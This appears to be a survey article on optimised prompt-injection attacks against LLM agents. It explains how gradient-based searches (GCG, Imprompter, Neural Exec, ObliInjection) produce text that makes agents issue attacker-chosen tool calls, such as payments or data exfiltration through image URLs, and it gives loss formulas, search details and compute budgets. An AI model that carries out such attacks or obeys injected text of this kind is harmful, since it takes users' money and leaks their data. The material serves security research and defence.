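# Optimised Prompt Attacks That Make LLM Agents Misuse Tools, and Their Transfer Across Models

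## LLM agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An LLM agent combines a large language model (LLM), which generates text in response to text, with software called the runtime, which executes parts of the model's output as commands. These commands, known as tool calls, can send an email, fetch a web page or pay a bill. Anyone who can steer what the model writes can therefore reach the user's money, files and messages. One way to do this is prompt injection, which means planting text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. People wrote the first injections by hand, but researchers have since built programs that search for attack text by testing and scoring many candidates. Some of these optimised attacks also work on models that weren't used in the search, which is called transfer.

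### One pass through the loop

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. It only writes a request in a fixed format, and other code carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the same cycle into five steps: the application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the application executes it, the application sends everything back with the output, and the model answers or makes further calls.

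*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a short example of this cycle going wrong. The agent is an assistant for a fictitious bank, built on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. The user asks how much they spent on a New Year's gift for a friend. The model doesn't have this information, so it writes a call to a tool that lists recent transactions. The runtime runs the query and adds the result to the model's input, which now includes 100 for a pizza party, 200 for a "New year gift", a Spotify subscription and a phone. The model continues from this text and would normally answer "200".

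One entry in the list, however, is an incoming payment of 10 whose subject line contains an instruction for the AI assistant to send money to an account the user does not know before doing the user's task. The undefended model wrote the payment call, the runtime executed it, and the model then answered the question about the gift. The benchmark scored the user's task as solved and the attack as successful. The user's only warning was a passing mention at the start of the reply that the transaction had gone out.

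Tool-call syntax varies by vendor. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes three families: calls that look like Python functions (the GLM models), calls in JSON (Mistral's models), and calls wrapped in XML-like tags. Some models also emit a special token before a call. In each case, the runtime scans the output as the model produces it, pauses generation when it detects the syntax, executes the call and inserts the result. The user normally sees none of this. An attacker who knows which syntax a model uses can try to make the model produce it.

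### One sequence of tokens

The model received the bank's own records and the stranger's note in the same way. A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), so a chat template first converts the conversation into that form. It joins the messages and puts control tokens between them to mark who is speaking. The model-hosting company Hugging Face stresses in its guide *Chat templates* that the resulting chat is "still just a sequence of tokens".

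OpenAI's guide to harmony, the format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, shows the whole string. Each message consists of an opening marker, a short header that names the role, a second marker, the content, and a closing marker. The developer's instructions and the tool definitions come near the start. The user's question follows, then the model's tool call, then the tool's output under a header with the tool's name, and the model continues from there. OpenAI ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict, from highest priority to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

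That ranking describes how the model should behave, but nothing in the model's architecture enforces it. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, point out that only the markers distinguish system text from tool output, and that the same attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another) processes both. So the attacker does not need to break out of the tool message. In the bank run, the model followed the note even though it was in the tool's response, where outside data belongs.

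Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, compared prompt injection to a computer executing whatever data it loads. The comparison seems to describe the risk fairly, but a model follows planted text only some of the time, which is why research on these attacks so often reports success rates.

### An image is a web request

An image in a chat agent's reply can work as a tool call. Many chat agents display their output as Markdown, a light notation for formatting text. To show an image, the model writes an exclamation mark, a label in square brackets and a web address in parentheses, and the user's browser then fetches whatever is at that address. As with any tool call, the model writes text in a fixed syntax and software acts on it outside the chat.

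The fetch can also carry information out. A web address may contain arbitrary text, and the server that receives the request can record that text along with the user's network address. If the server returns a single transparent pixel, the user sees nothing. An agent with no email tool or other declared way of contacting anyone can therefore still send private data to a stranger (exfiltration), and a developer who checks only the agent's list of functions will miss this capability. Fu and colleagues used an image fetch this way in their attack on Mistral's chat agent, Le Chat.

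### Who attacks whom

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, partly because similar search methods work for both. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who types something meant to make the model produce content its developer forbids, such as instructions for a phishing site. In a prompt injection, someone else writes the text, and the agent's user is usually the victim because the attack harms their accounts and data.

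A bank agent is supposed to make payments, so an injected payment request need not contain anything that a content policy would forbid. Training models to refuse harmful requests therefore helps only when the injected request looks harmful. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hand-written injection that asked a bank agent to email out the user's details. When the injection asked only for the password, it failed every time on all the models tested except Llama-4. When it left out the password and asked for other personal data, it succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 93% of cases. The researchers suspect that safety training made the models cautious about passwords, but that caution did not extend to an account balance or a home address.

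Prompt injections can be direct or indirect. A direct injection comes through the user's input and tries to override the application developer's instructions. An indirect injection is contained in content that the agent retrieves while working, such as a web page, an email or the subject line of a payment.

These distinctions are harder to apply when a user pastes in a prompt they found online. Fu and colleagues imagine a job applicant who finds a prompt on a prompt-sharing site that claims to polish cover letters, and gives it to a chat agent along with her letter. The agent sends her personal details to the attacker's server and returns an empty reply, so she moves on. The prompt arrived in the user's own turn, as a jailbreak would. But she is the victim and doesn't know what the prompt asks for, so this is prompt injection if attacks are classified by who attacks and who is harmed. Greshake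 and colleagues also count it as prompt injection, listing "user-driven injections" beside poisoned web pages and emails. It is not strictly indirect, because the agent retrieved nothing.

This case also evades precautions aimed at retrieved content. Under a ranking like OpenAI's, pasted text has the same authority as the user's own words, so training a model to distrust tool output does not necessarily make it distrust pasted text. Alizadeh and colleagues exclude the case by assuming that users do not copy prompts from untrusted sources, and Hofer and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control the user's input. These are reasonable limits for an experiment, but the resulting success rates do not cover the case of the job applicant.

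### From hand-written text to search

Greshake and colleagues named indirect injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built around GPT-4. Text hidden from human visitors to a web page could influence Bing Chat when it read the page. They wrote their attacks in ordinary language, which took little skill and almost no knowledge of the model. They noted that earlier attacks on machine-learning systems had typically needed optimisation algorithms and some expertise.

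Attackers optimise prompts mostly because wording strongly affects whether an attack succeeds, and people are poor at guessing which wording will work. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a hand-written message telling the agent that an important task had to come before the user's request. Against GPT-4o, a version that named neither the user nor the model succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Addressing the model by the wrong name cut that to 23.7%. Even a small search helped, as choosing the best of four phrasings for each case raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points over the best single phrasing.

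Automated search tries a very large number of candidate attacks, using the target's responses or its internal gradients to decide what to try next. Hofer and colleagues tested the small open model Qwen3-4B in a simulated Slack workspace. Attacks from a search in which one language model writes and revises attacks on another worked about 67% of the time, compared with about 25% for a bare command planted in the data. The text a search produces also doesn't have to read like an instruction, or even like language.

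Search also matters to defenders, because a test with fixed phrases can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that it is easy to build a defence that stops one known phrase. An adaptive attack, one designed or searched for with the defence in place, is a much harder test.

### Access and counting

The attacker's access to the model limits how they can search. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs to the target model and read its answers, as with a commercial model behind an interface. This attacker can also run a white-box search on a similar open model, called a surrogate, and hope that the result transfers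 to the target.

An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their knowledge of the situation. Hofer and colleagues distinguish an attack tuned to one known user task from a task-universal attack. The latter is a single injection optimised to work across many tasks, because the attacker cannot know what the user will ask for.

Two measures of success recur in this literature. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim. Success@N is the share of test cases in which at least one of N separate attempts succeeds. The two can differ widely. Suppose one attack always succeeds on the same tenth of cases and fails on the rest, while another has a 10% chance of succeeding on any case. Both have an attack success rate of 10%, but after four independent attempts per case, the first has compromised 10% of cases and the second about 34%.

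The results for GPT-5 were similar. Hofer and colleagues optimised each attack four times from different random starts and ran each injection six times. Attacks tuned to single tasks had a success rate of 4.5% and a Success@4 of roughly 14%. Task-universal attacks had almost the same success rate, 4.7%, but a Success@4 of 30%. Success@4 is probably more relevant to someone who can send a hundred emails, and the success rate to a developer estimating the risk from one poisoned document.

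### AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on agents comes from AgentDojo, the test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four settings in which an agent works with tools and changing data. Each setting has user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals. The security test cases pair every user task with every injection task in the same setting.

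| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | Transfer as much money as possible to the attacker |

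The 2024 release has 629 such pairs, and Hofer and colleagues put the total at over 900 by 2026. The attack text goes into placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or the contents of a file. User tasks can need up to 18 tool calls in a row, so the agent has to plan, and the attack has to work despite that planning.

After each run, AgentDojo uses fixed code to check the state of the environment, such as whether the money moved or the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over using another language model as a judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. Judges also make plain mistakes. Hofer and colleagues used one to guide their search on Qwen3-4B, and only 52.3% of the cases it marked as successes were successes according to AgentDojo's own checks.

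AgentDojo reports the attack success rate alongside two measures of usefulness. One is the share of user tasks solved with no attack present, and the other is the share of test cases in which the agent solves the user's task under attack without harmful side effects. The three figures need to be read together because an agent can resist an attack simply by being too weak to carry it out. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often tried to follow the attacker's instructions but failed. An attack also counts as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's whole goal. One travel goal, which combined booking an expensive hotel with emailing out the user's personal information, never succeeded against GPT-4o, although the model often did one of the two.

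*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) documents cases in AgentDojo where the injected text overwrites something the user's task depends on. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the injection has replaced the bill's contents, even an agent that resists the attack can't complete the task, so the benchmark understates usefulness under attack. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the original attack goals that involved leaking data also covered only data in the content the attacker controlled, not everything the agent had seen while working. Their banking extension covers the wider case, and simple hand-written injections succeeded there about 20% of the time on average. Researchers still use AgentDojo widely despite these flaws. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four settings, and judged success from the final state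 of the environment and the record of tool calls.

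## Tool misuse as a target for optimisation

An automated search needs a score to rank candidate attacks. Recording only whether the agent misused a tool makes a poor score, because nearly all early candidates fail, which gives the search no direction. Attackers who can read a model's probabilities get a finer score by writing down the text the agent would produce if the attack worked and computing how likely the model is to produce it.

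### What counts as misuse

Tool misuse is a tool call that serves the attacker's aim and that the user did not want. If an agent misreads a name and emails the wrong colleague, this is an ordinary error, because no attacker gains from it. If the attacker and the user want the same call, it isn't misuse either. Hofer and colleagues used a language model to judge attacks during their search, and they told the judge what to do when both goals need the same calls. It should look for other clues about which goal the agent is following, and give a middling to high score if it finds none.

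The form of a tool call doesn't show whether it is misuse. When a user asks about hotels in Lisbon, an agent might write a Markdown image whose address leads to a photo of one. Under attack, it might instead write one whose address leads to the attacker's server and contains the user's name and phone number. Both are valid, and the runtime handles them in the same way. As Fu and colleagues put it, loading an image "can be fine or problematic" depending on the task. Checking the address helps only if someone knows which servers the user has reason to contact.

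A malicious call can differ from the legitimate one by less than a whole address. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) is a benchmark of near-target injections, in which the attacker's call closely resembles the one the agent should make next. The attacker's version either changes one key argument of that call or applies a related tool to the same objects. Key arguments include amounts, dates and recipients, and amounts and dates change only by a small step. For example, the agent might pay the right sum at the right time to the wrong person. The benchmark does not count changes to free text, such as the body of an email, and this probably makes automatic checking easier. The definition of misuse does cover such changes, so adding a phishing link to an email to the right colleague would still qualify.

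Nobody can reliably identify misuse from the tool call alone. An attacker doesn't need to, because they can choose a call they know the user would not want and search for text that makes the agent issue it.

### Turning the aim into a loss

A language model generates text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole tool call is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given all the text before that token.

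Fu and colleagues turn this into a loss, which is a number that the search tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log P(y \mid [c; x])$$

Here $c$ is the conversation so far, $x$ is the attack text and $y$ is the text of the wanted call. The square brackets mean that the chat template joins the conversation and the attack text into one input, and the vertical bar means "given". The search changes only $x$ and keeps the model's weights, the conversation and the wanted call fixed.

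The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token of the call adds a term to the loss. A token with probability 1 adds nothing, one with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to write the call.

Text tuned on a single conversation may depend on some accident of that conversation, and the attacker rarely knows what the victim will have typed. The loss therefore averages over a set $D$ of conversations, each paired with its own wanted call:

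$$\mathcal{L}(x, D) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j=1}^{|D|} \log P\big(y^{(j)} \mid [c^{(j)}; x]\big)$$

The number of pairs is $|D|$, and $j$ indexes them. The formula has only one $x$, so the same attack text has to work in every conversation.

Averaging logarithms also penalises attacks that work in only some of the conversations. Suppose one candidate produces the call the attacker wants with probability 0.9 in one conversation and 0.001 in another, while a second does so with probability 0.4 in both. The first has the higher average probability (0.45 against 0.40), but its loss is about 3.5, compared with 0.9 for the second. The search would keep the second, which is probably the better choice for an attacker who can't pick the conversation.

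### Why a jailbreak has an easier target

This loss comes from work on jailbreaks. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) minimised the same negative log-probability, but their $y$ was only the opening of an agreeable reply, the word "Sure" followed by a restatement of the request. Their intuition was that a model whose most likely opening is agreement will most likely continue with the forbidden content.

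They had two reasons for not targeting a complete harmful answer. Many answers would suit the jailbreaker, and some may be more probable than the one chosen as the target. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a single attack text that would work for many. A target can also be too short. An attack aimed only at the word "Sure" might succeed by changing the subject, for example by telling the model to tell a joke instead. Repeating the request in the target ties the agreement to the original question.

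A tool call leaves much less room for error than a jailbroken answer, which still works with a typo in it. If a bracket is missing, the runtime may not recognise the call, and if one letter of the destination address is wrong, the data goes to somebody else's server or nowhere. Fu and colleagues argue that an attack on tool use therefore can't rely, as a jailbreak does, on the model to complete the text by itself.

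*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) optimised images to make a model print a fixed sentence containing a web address. Its standard for success was similarly strict. The output had to match the sentence exactly, apart from spaces at either end, because a garbled address could make the attack useless.

Small uncertainties add up quickly over a call. Take a call of 30 tokens, each with probability 0.97 when the tokens before it are correct:

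$$0.97^{30} \approx 0.40 \qquad\qquad 0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$$

If a model gives each token of a 30-token tool call a probability of 0.97, it writes the whole call only 40% of the time. Raising each token's probability to 0.99 brings this to 74%, and a 95% chance would need about 0.998 per token. One weak token can lower the call's probability as much as thirty slightly uncertain ones. If 29 tokens have probability 0.999 and the last has 0.5, the whole call has a probability of about 0.49.

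These figures assume that the software samples tokens according to their probabilities. Some systems instead always take the most probable token, so a call whose tokens each have probability 0.97 is produced in full every time. But if any token of the call is only the second most likely at its position, the call fails on every attempt with that input.

### Fixed calls and calls that depend on the conversation

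Some attacks need the same tool call whatever the user has been discussing, so an attacker who wants to delete the user's emails can use one $y$ for every conversation. A call that leaks the user's personal details has to change each time, because it must include details the attacker doesn't know in advance.

Bailey and colleagues handled both cases by defining the target as a function of the context. For the fixed sentence, the function returned the same string whatever the user had typed. For their leak attack, it returned a call to a hypothetical email function, addressed to the attacker, with the user's text copied into the body. They counted the attack as a success only if the model wrote a valid call that had the right address and contained all of the user's text.

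The attack by Fu and colleagues has to select information from the conversation as well as copy it, so every training conversation needs an example of the right selection. For a version that leaks keywords, they took 100 conversations from a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. They asked the model under attack to list the keywords in each and placed its answers inside the call syntax, because they considered it more efficient to train the attack on keywords the model itself had produced. For a version that leaks personal information, they identified the details by hand in 24 training conversations, starting from a draft by GPT-4o.

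These targets are more specific than the attacker needs. A web address with four of the five target keywords, or with all five in another order, does not count as $y$ but leaks nearly the same information. The probability of the exact target therefore understates how often such an attack would be useful. The surrounding syntax and the attacker's domain, however, still have to be exact. Fu and colleagues measure syntax and leaked content separately, first checking the form of the call against a pattern and then counting how many of the leaked words appear in the conversation.

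### Extra weight on the opening syntax

The loss so far treats a token of the function name like a token of the leaked data, although an error in the function name usually ruins the whole attack. Fu and colleagues correct for this with a second term. They take the longest opening that all the target calls share and call it $y_{syn}$. For the browser tool of ChatGLM, a chat agent built on the GLM models, this consists of the function name, an opening parenthesis and the attacker's domain. The extra term is the loss for that opening alone:

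$$\mathcal{L}_{syn}(x, D) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j=1}^{|D|} \log P\big(y_{syn} \mid [c^{(j)}; x]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{joint} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{syn}$$

The opening is already part of $y$, so the second term counts its tokens again. Each opening token has a weight of $1+\lambda$, and every later token has a weight of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, each opening token has twice the weight of a later one.

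Two candidates might each produce the exact target with probability 0.40 in some conversation. With the first, the model writes the correct opening half the time and then completes the exact call with probability 0.8. With the second, it writes the correct opening 80% of the time and then completes the exact call with probability 0.5. Their ordinary losses are equal, but with $\lambda = 1$ the joint loss is about 1.61 for the first and 1.14 for the second, so the search selects the second. This helps the attacker because many of the runs that open correctly but miss the exact target would still send out some of the user's data.

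The opening probably also matters because, once the model has written the start of an address on the attacker's server, words from the conversation become a more natural continuation. In this respect it works a little like the "Sure" of a jailbreak, although the two kinds of target differ. Failures on commercial chat agents are consistent with this explanation. The agent mostly replied with a plain list of keywords, so it had selected the information but had not written the call around it.

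The benefit of the extra weight is less clear. Fu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 in six of their twelve published text attacks and to between 0.1 and 0.5 in four. They set it to zero in the other two, both aimed at GLM-4's browser tool. Those two produced correct syntax in 92.4% and 87.0% of local tests, within the range of 79% to 100% for the ten attacks with extra weight. The attacks differed in model, tool and starting text, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of $\lambda$, but they do show that an attack can reach high syntactic accuracy without the extra weight.

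### Targeting a promise to act

For their gradient-based search, Hofer and colleagues used a plain-language promise, rather than the tool call, as the target $y$. They had a language model write the promise from each attacker's goal, so a goal of deleting all files became "I will delete all files in the directory". They chose this because a call in JSON takes many tokens and breaks easily. By the arithmetic above, an ordinary sentence is a better target because it tends to have fewer tokens, and most of them are already likely once the model has started to agree.

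If an attack gets the model to promise an action, the model still has to write a correct tool call before anything changes in the user's accounts. This resembles a jailbreak, in which the attack forces the opening of the response and the model completes it. Hofer and colleagues tested attacks on Qwen3-4B with a reduced set of AgentDojo tasks. Attacks optimised to produce a promise succeeded in about 13% of attempts, compared with about 5% for those optimised to produce the exact JSON call.

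The gap was much smaller for Success@N, at about 35% against 30%. The promise target seems to have made attacks more reliable without greatly increasing the number of cases in which they could work. The result comes from one small model and one search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which swaps single tokens. It mostly shows which target GCG could use well with a limited budget, and a stronger search might do better with the exact call.

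The choice also depends on what the attack text contains. The injections in Hofer and colleagues' experiments state the attacker's goal in readable words, with 15 optimised tokens before it and 15 after. If the goal is to send an email, the model can copy the recipient and message from the injection and take the format from the agent's tool definitions, so it mainly needs to accept the instruction.

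Fu and colleagues wanted text whose purpose a reader could not see, so they could not include a plain instruction. They also wanted the victim not to notice the attack. A reply announcing that the agent will send her phone number to a stranger would alert her, whereas the runtime hides the syntax of a tool call from her. A promise to act therefore seems a sensible optimisation target for an injection buried in an email, but a poor one for a disguised prompt that leaks data through the chat reply.

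### One injection for many tasks

Hofer and colleagues write the objective of a task-universal attack over $k$ test cases. In the notation used so far, it is:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{k} P\big(y^{(i)} \mid C(c^{(i)}, x)\big)$$

The symbol $c^{(i)}$ now covers everything in the agent's input that the attacker doesn't control, including the system prompt, the user's request and the tool definitions. The function $C$ inserts the attack text into the content that the agent retrieves, and $\arg\max$ picks the $x$ that makes the sum largest. *ToolTweak* (2025) uses a similar sum over user queries, where the attacker publishes a tool and searches for a name and description that make agents choose it.

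This formula adds probabilities, while the loss used by Fu and colleagues averages their logarithms. The two can rank candidates differently. In the earlier example, the sum would be higher for the candidate that works well in one conversation and almost never in the other. In practice the difference is smaller than it looks, because the GCG search that Hofer and colleagues ran for this objective minimises an average loss.

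The more important difference is that the cases vary more. Each leak attack on chat agents had to work across many conversations, but with a single aim and call format. In the task-universal setting, the user's task, the available tools and the attacker's goal all change. The search therefore optimises only the text before and after the goal, and the attacker inserts the goal for each case. Hofer and colleagues trained on 18 pairs, combining three user tasks with two attacker goals in each of three AgentDojo settings, and kept the travel setting for testing.

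With GCG on Qwen3-4B, text optimised for 18 cases at once succeeded in 24.1% of attempts, about as often as text tuned to a single task (23.0%). Hofer and colleagues suggest that optimising over many tasks helps the search escape local optima, which are texts that no single swap can improve even though much better ones exist.

They also help explain why these attacks generalise. By the time the agent reads the injection, its input already describes the tools, their arguments and the format for calling them, so the attack text doesn't need to encode any of this. The text has to make the model treat the inserted goal as its task, and the model can then find the right tool and write the call as it would for the user. The same text around the inserted goal can therefore lead to an email in one setting and a bank transfer in another.

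*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) gives some independent support for this. Its experiments on Qwen3-8B, a somewhat larger model from the same family, removed parts of the context and measured the probability that the reply would begin with the tool-call marker. The model strongly favoured opening a call when only the format template was present, and this tendency almost disappeared without the template. When the context included the template and the role instructions but no tool descriptions, the average probability was 0.95 for neutrally worded requests and 0.41 for requests that asked for analysis. The model still opened calls when the user's turn was empty, a greeting or unrelated.

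These experiments did not involve attacks and measured only the first token, so they don't show that the model would go on to write a call that serves an attacker. They do suggest that an agent with a call format in its context may start a call with little prompting, so an injection would mainly have to influence which tool the model names and what arguments it fills in. A near-target injection has even less to change. If the agent was already about to make a payment and the attacker wants only a different recipient, most tokens of the wanted call are already likely, and nearly all of the loss comes from the few tokens of the account number.

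## Searching for attack text with gradients

A loss measures how close a given text comes to producing the output the attacker wants, so the attacker searches for a text with a low loss. An attacker who has the model's weights usually does this with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 for finding jailbreaks. GCG changes the text one token at a time and uses gradients to choose which replacements to test.

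### Why ordinary gradient descent fails on text

Gradient descent improves an input through many small changes. With an image, the attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel's value, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The result is still an image, so Fu and colleagues could use a standard optimiser for their images and only had to clip values that left the valid range.

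A token is one entry in a fixed vocabulary, so it can't change slightly. To calculate gradients, software represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers, but a small step along it might produce 0.97 of the original token, 0.02 of another and traces of thousands more, a mixture that doesn't correspond to any text.

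The attacker could instead test every possible single-token replacement and keep the best. With a text of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this means computing the loss about three million times for each change, and an attack may need hundreds of changes.

### One step of GCG

GCG avoids most of that work by estimating the effect of each swap before testing any. Wang, Jia and Gong (2025), in *ObliInjection*, explain the estimate as a Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line near the current text. For a swap at position $i$, it comes to:

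$$\mathcal{L}(x') \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + g_{i,\text{new}} - g_{i,\text{old}}$$

Here $x$ is the current text and $x'$ is the text after the swap. The two $g$ terms are the gradient's entries for the new and old tokens at that position. A single gradient calculation gives the entries for every token at every position, so the attacker gets all three million estimates using roughly as much computation as testing a few candidates.

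For each position, the search then shortlists the tokens with the lowest gradient entries and draws a random sample from them. It computes the exact loss for every sampled swap, makes the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats the process from the new text.

An example with invented numbers shows why the exact calculation is necessary. The text is "blue door", which has two tokens and a loss of 3.0, and the vocabulary has six words. The gradient entries of the current tokens are 0.2 for "blue" and 0.4 for "door". The search shortlists three replacements for each position and draws two of the three at random.

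| Swap | Gradient entry of the new token | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue → tax | −1.3 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| blue → seven | −0.9 | 1.9 | not drawn |
| blue → run | −0.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| door → moss | −1.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| door → seven | −0.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| door → run | −0.2 | 2.4 | not drawn |

Replacing "blue" with "tax" has the best estimate but makes the attack worse. The search picks "blue seven" instead, which has a loss of 2.2 and raises the probability of the wanted output from about 5% to about 11%. The search then computes a new gradient, because the effect of changing "blue" may be different now that "seven" follows it.

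The estimates are poor because a straight-line approximation holds only for small changes, and replacing a token changes its one-hot vector completely. GCG therefore tests many candidates instead of taking the top of the shortlist. The method is also greedy, so it takes the best swap available now even if a worse one would have led to a better result later.

### Adapting the search to tool calls

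Fu and colleagues faced a harder search than the one GCG was built for, because their target tool call changed with each conversation. They kept the basic GCG step and changed the procedure around it.

Fu and colleagues started their search from a plain-language instruction that roughly described the aim, and inserted punctuation marks to give the search more tokens to change. Earlier searches typically started from a meaningless string, such as a row of exclamation marks, but the team found that this made their harder objective almost impossible to reach.

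The search improved some attacks much more than others. For image fetches on Mistral-Nemo, the two starting texts already produced correct syntax in 73.0% and 64.3% of local tests, and the search raised both to about 90%. For image fetches on GLM-4, neither the starting texts nor a separate hand-written instruction used for comparison ever worked, but the optimised versions reached 89.6% and 84.0%. On Llama-3.1-70B, a hand-written instruction reached 72.3% and the two optimised texts reached 79.0% and 81.6%, so the search made little difference to reliability.

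Computing the loss over all 100 training conversations for every candidate would have been very slow, so each round used a random subset for both the gradient and the exact losses. This makes the scores noisier, because a candidate may do well on the conversations drawn in that round but not on the others.

The search therefore kept the ten best texts found so far. Each round scored these ten and the new candidates on the same fresh subset, so a text that had scored well by luck in one round could be dropped in the next. The search could also go back to an earlier text if every new swap was worse. At the end, the researchers tested the final ten texts on separate conversations and published the one that performed best. They also restricted which tokens the search could use, mainly to make the result unreadable.

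A university laboratory could obtain the necessary hardware. Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) and GLM-4 (9 billion) each fitted on one 48 GB NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, while Llama-3.1-70B needed three 80 GB A100 cards. The twelve published text attacks took between 6 and 44 hours each, and nine of them took less than 24 hours.

These times understate the total computing time, since the researchers tried various combinations of settings and published the best results. Their most accurate attack on personal information took 16 hours, but it started from a hand-edited version of the text that the 44-hour run produced.

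### Text that makes an instruction take effect

The attacks by Fu and colleagues hide the whole instruction in optimised text. An attacker who does not need to hide the instruction can leave it readable and optimise only the text around it. Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, call the readable part the payload and the surrounding text the execution trigger. Hand-written triggers include commands to ignore earlier instructions. Neural Exec instead uses a version of GCG to find a prefix and a suffix that serve as the trigger.

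In one example, the user asks the model to translate an article about the mandolin into French. The middle of the article contains a payload, which is an instruction to persuade the user to log in to their bank through a supplied link. A trigger of 15 tokens before the payload and 5 after it made Mistral-7B abandon the translation and write several paragraphs recommending the link.

The search's target output is the model's answer to the payload alone. If the payload asks for a poem, a successful trigger makes the model drop the translation and write the poem. Pasquini and colleagues compare this to the "exec" call in an operating system, which replaces a running program with another.

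Their loss weights each token of the answer by the square of its distance from the end, so in a 100-token answer, the tenth token counts 81 times as much as the ninetieth. When the software computes the loss, it supplies the correct earlier tokens at each position. In real use the model has to produce those tokens itself, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Fu and colleagues address a similar problem by putting extra weight on the opening of a tool call.

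A trigger is more useful if it works with any payload and any task, so each step of the search drew a new batch of payloads and prompts. The payloads came from a public set of about 50,000 instructions, excluding those with very short answers. The prompts came from about a million possible combinations of task and content. Early steps could swap several tokens at once, but later steps could swap only one. The search ended when the loss on 100 held-out examples stopped falling, usually after 150 to 250 steps.

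Pasquini and colleagues also designed the triggers to keep working when other software processes a web page before the model reads it. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, which cuts documents into chunks and gives the model only the chunks that best match the user's question. An injection fails if this process splits it or doesn't select its chunk.

They banned line breaks from the injection because the software tends to split text there. They placed the injection inside ordinary text on the topic the user might ask about, so that the retrieval software would select it. The search put the injection at a random point in a varying passage each time, so that it would not depend on particular neighbouring text. The search also penalised candidates that greatly changed the passage's embedding, the list of numbers the retrieval software uses to judge what a text is about.

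Pasquini and colleagues compared their triggers with 12 hand-written ones on four open models and reported improvements of 200% to 500%, with a success rate of about 95% on Llama-3. The payloads mostly asked for text, such as an answer or a piece of code. The results show that optimised triggers can make a model follow a planted instruction, but not how often an agent would complete a correct tool call.

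### Content that arrives in an unknown order

An agent often reads material from several sources together, such as a hundred product reviews or ten search results. An attacker who writes one review doesn't know what the others contain or where their own will appear. Attack text optimised to work as the last review may fail when other reviews follow it.

ObliInjection, which Wang and colleagues released in December 2025, builds this uncertainty into the loss:

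$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S,\pi}\Big[-\log P\big(y \mid [s;\, \pi(S \cup \{x\})]\big)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is a stand-in for the application's instruction, such as a request to summarise reviews, and $S$ is a random set of other segments (reviews, articles or passages). $\pi$ puts the attacker's segment $x$ and the others into a random order, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such sets and orders. The attacker can't see the real instruction or segments in advance, so another language model writes imitations to use in the search.

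Computing this average exactly is impractical because even ten segments have more than 3.6 million possible orders. The search has to estimate the loss from a few random orders, and the estimate can be wrong. Suppose a text has a true average loss of 2.0 but scores 1.2 on the orders drawn. Plain GCG would choose it over a text that reliably scores 1.5. The ten-text list used by Fu and colleagues gives some protection, but each new score replaces the old one, so a single lucky draw can still determine which text the search builds on.

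Wang and colleagues' version, orderGCG, keeps a set of five texts and averages each one's loss over all the rounds it has been in the set. The lucky text might enter with a loss of 1.2, but further rounds would pull its average back towards 2.0, and better texts would replace it. The search also tries new swaps on all five texts, while plain GCG works on only one. After 200 rounds, the researchers chose the text that succeeded most often on a separate set of imitation segments.

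They removed each of the two changes in turn to test which mattered more. The table gives average success rates across seven open models when one segment of the input contained the attack.

| Loss | Search | Reviews (100 segments) | News articles (6) | Retrieved passages (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | orderGCG | 90.8% | 85.3% | 91.0% |
| Random orders | GCG | 28.0% | 61.5% | 55.7% |
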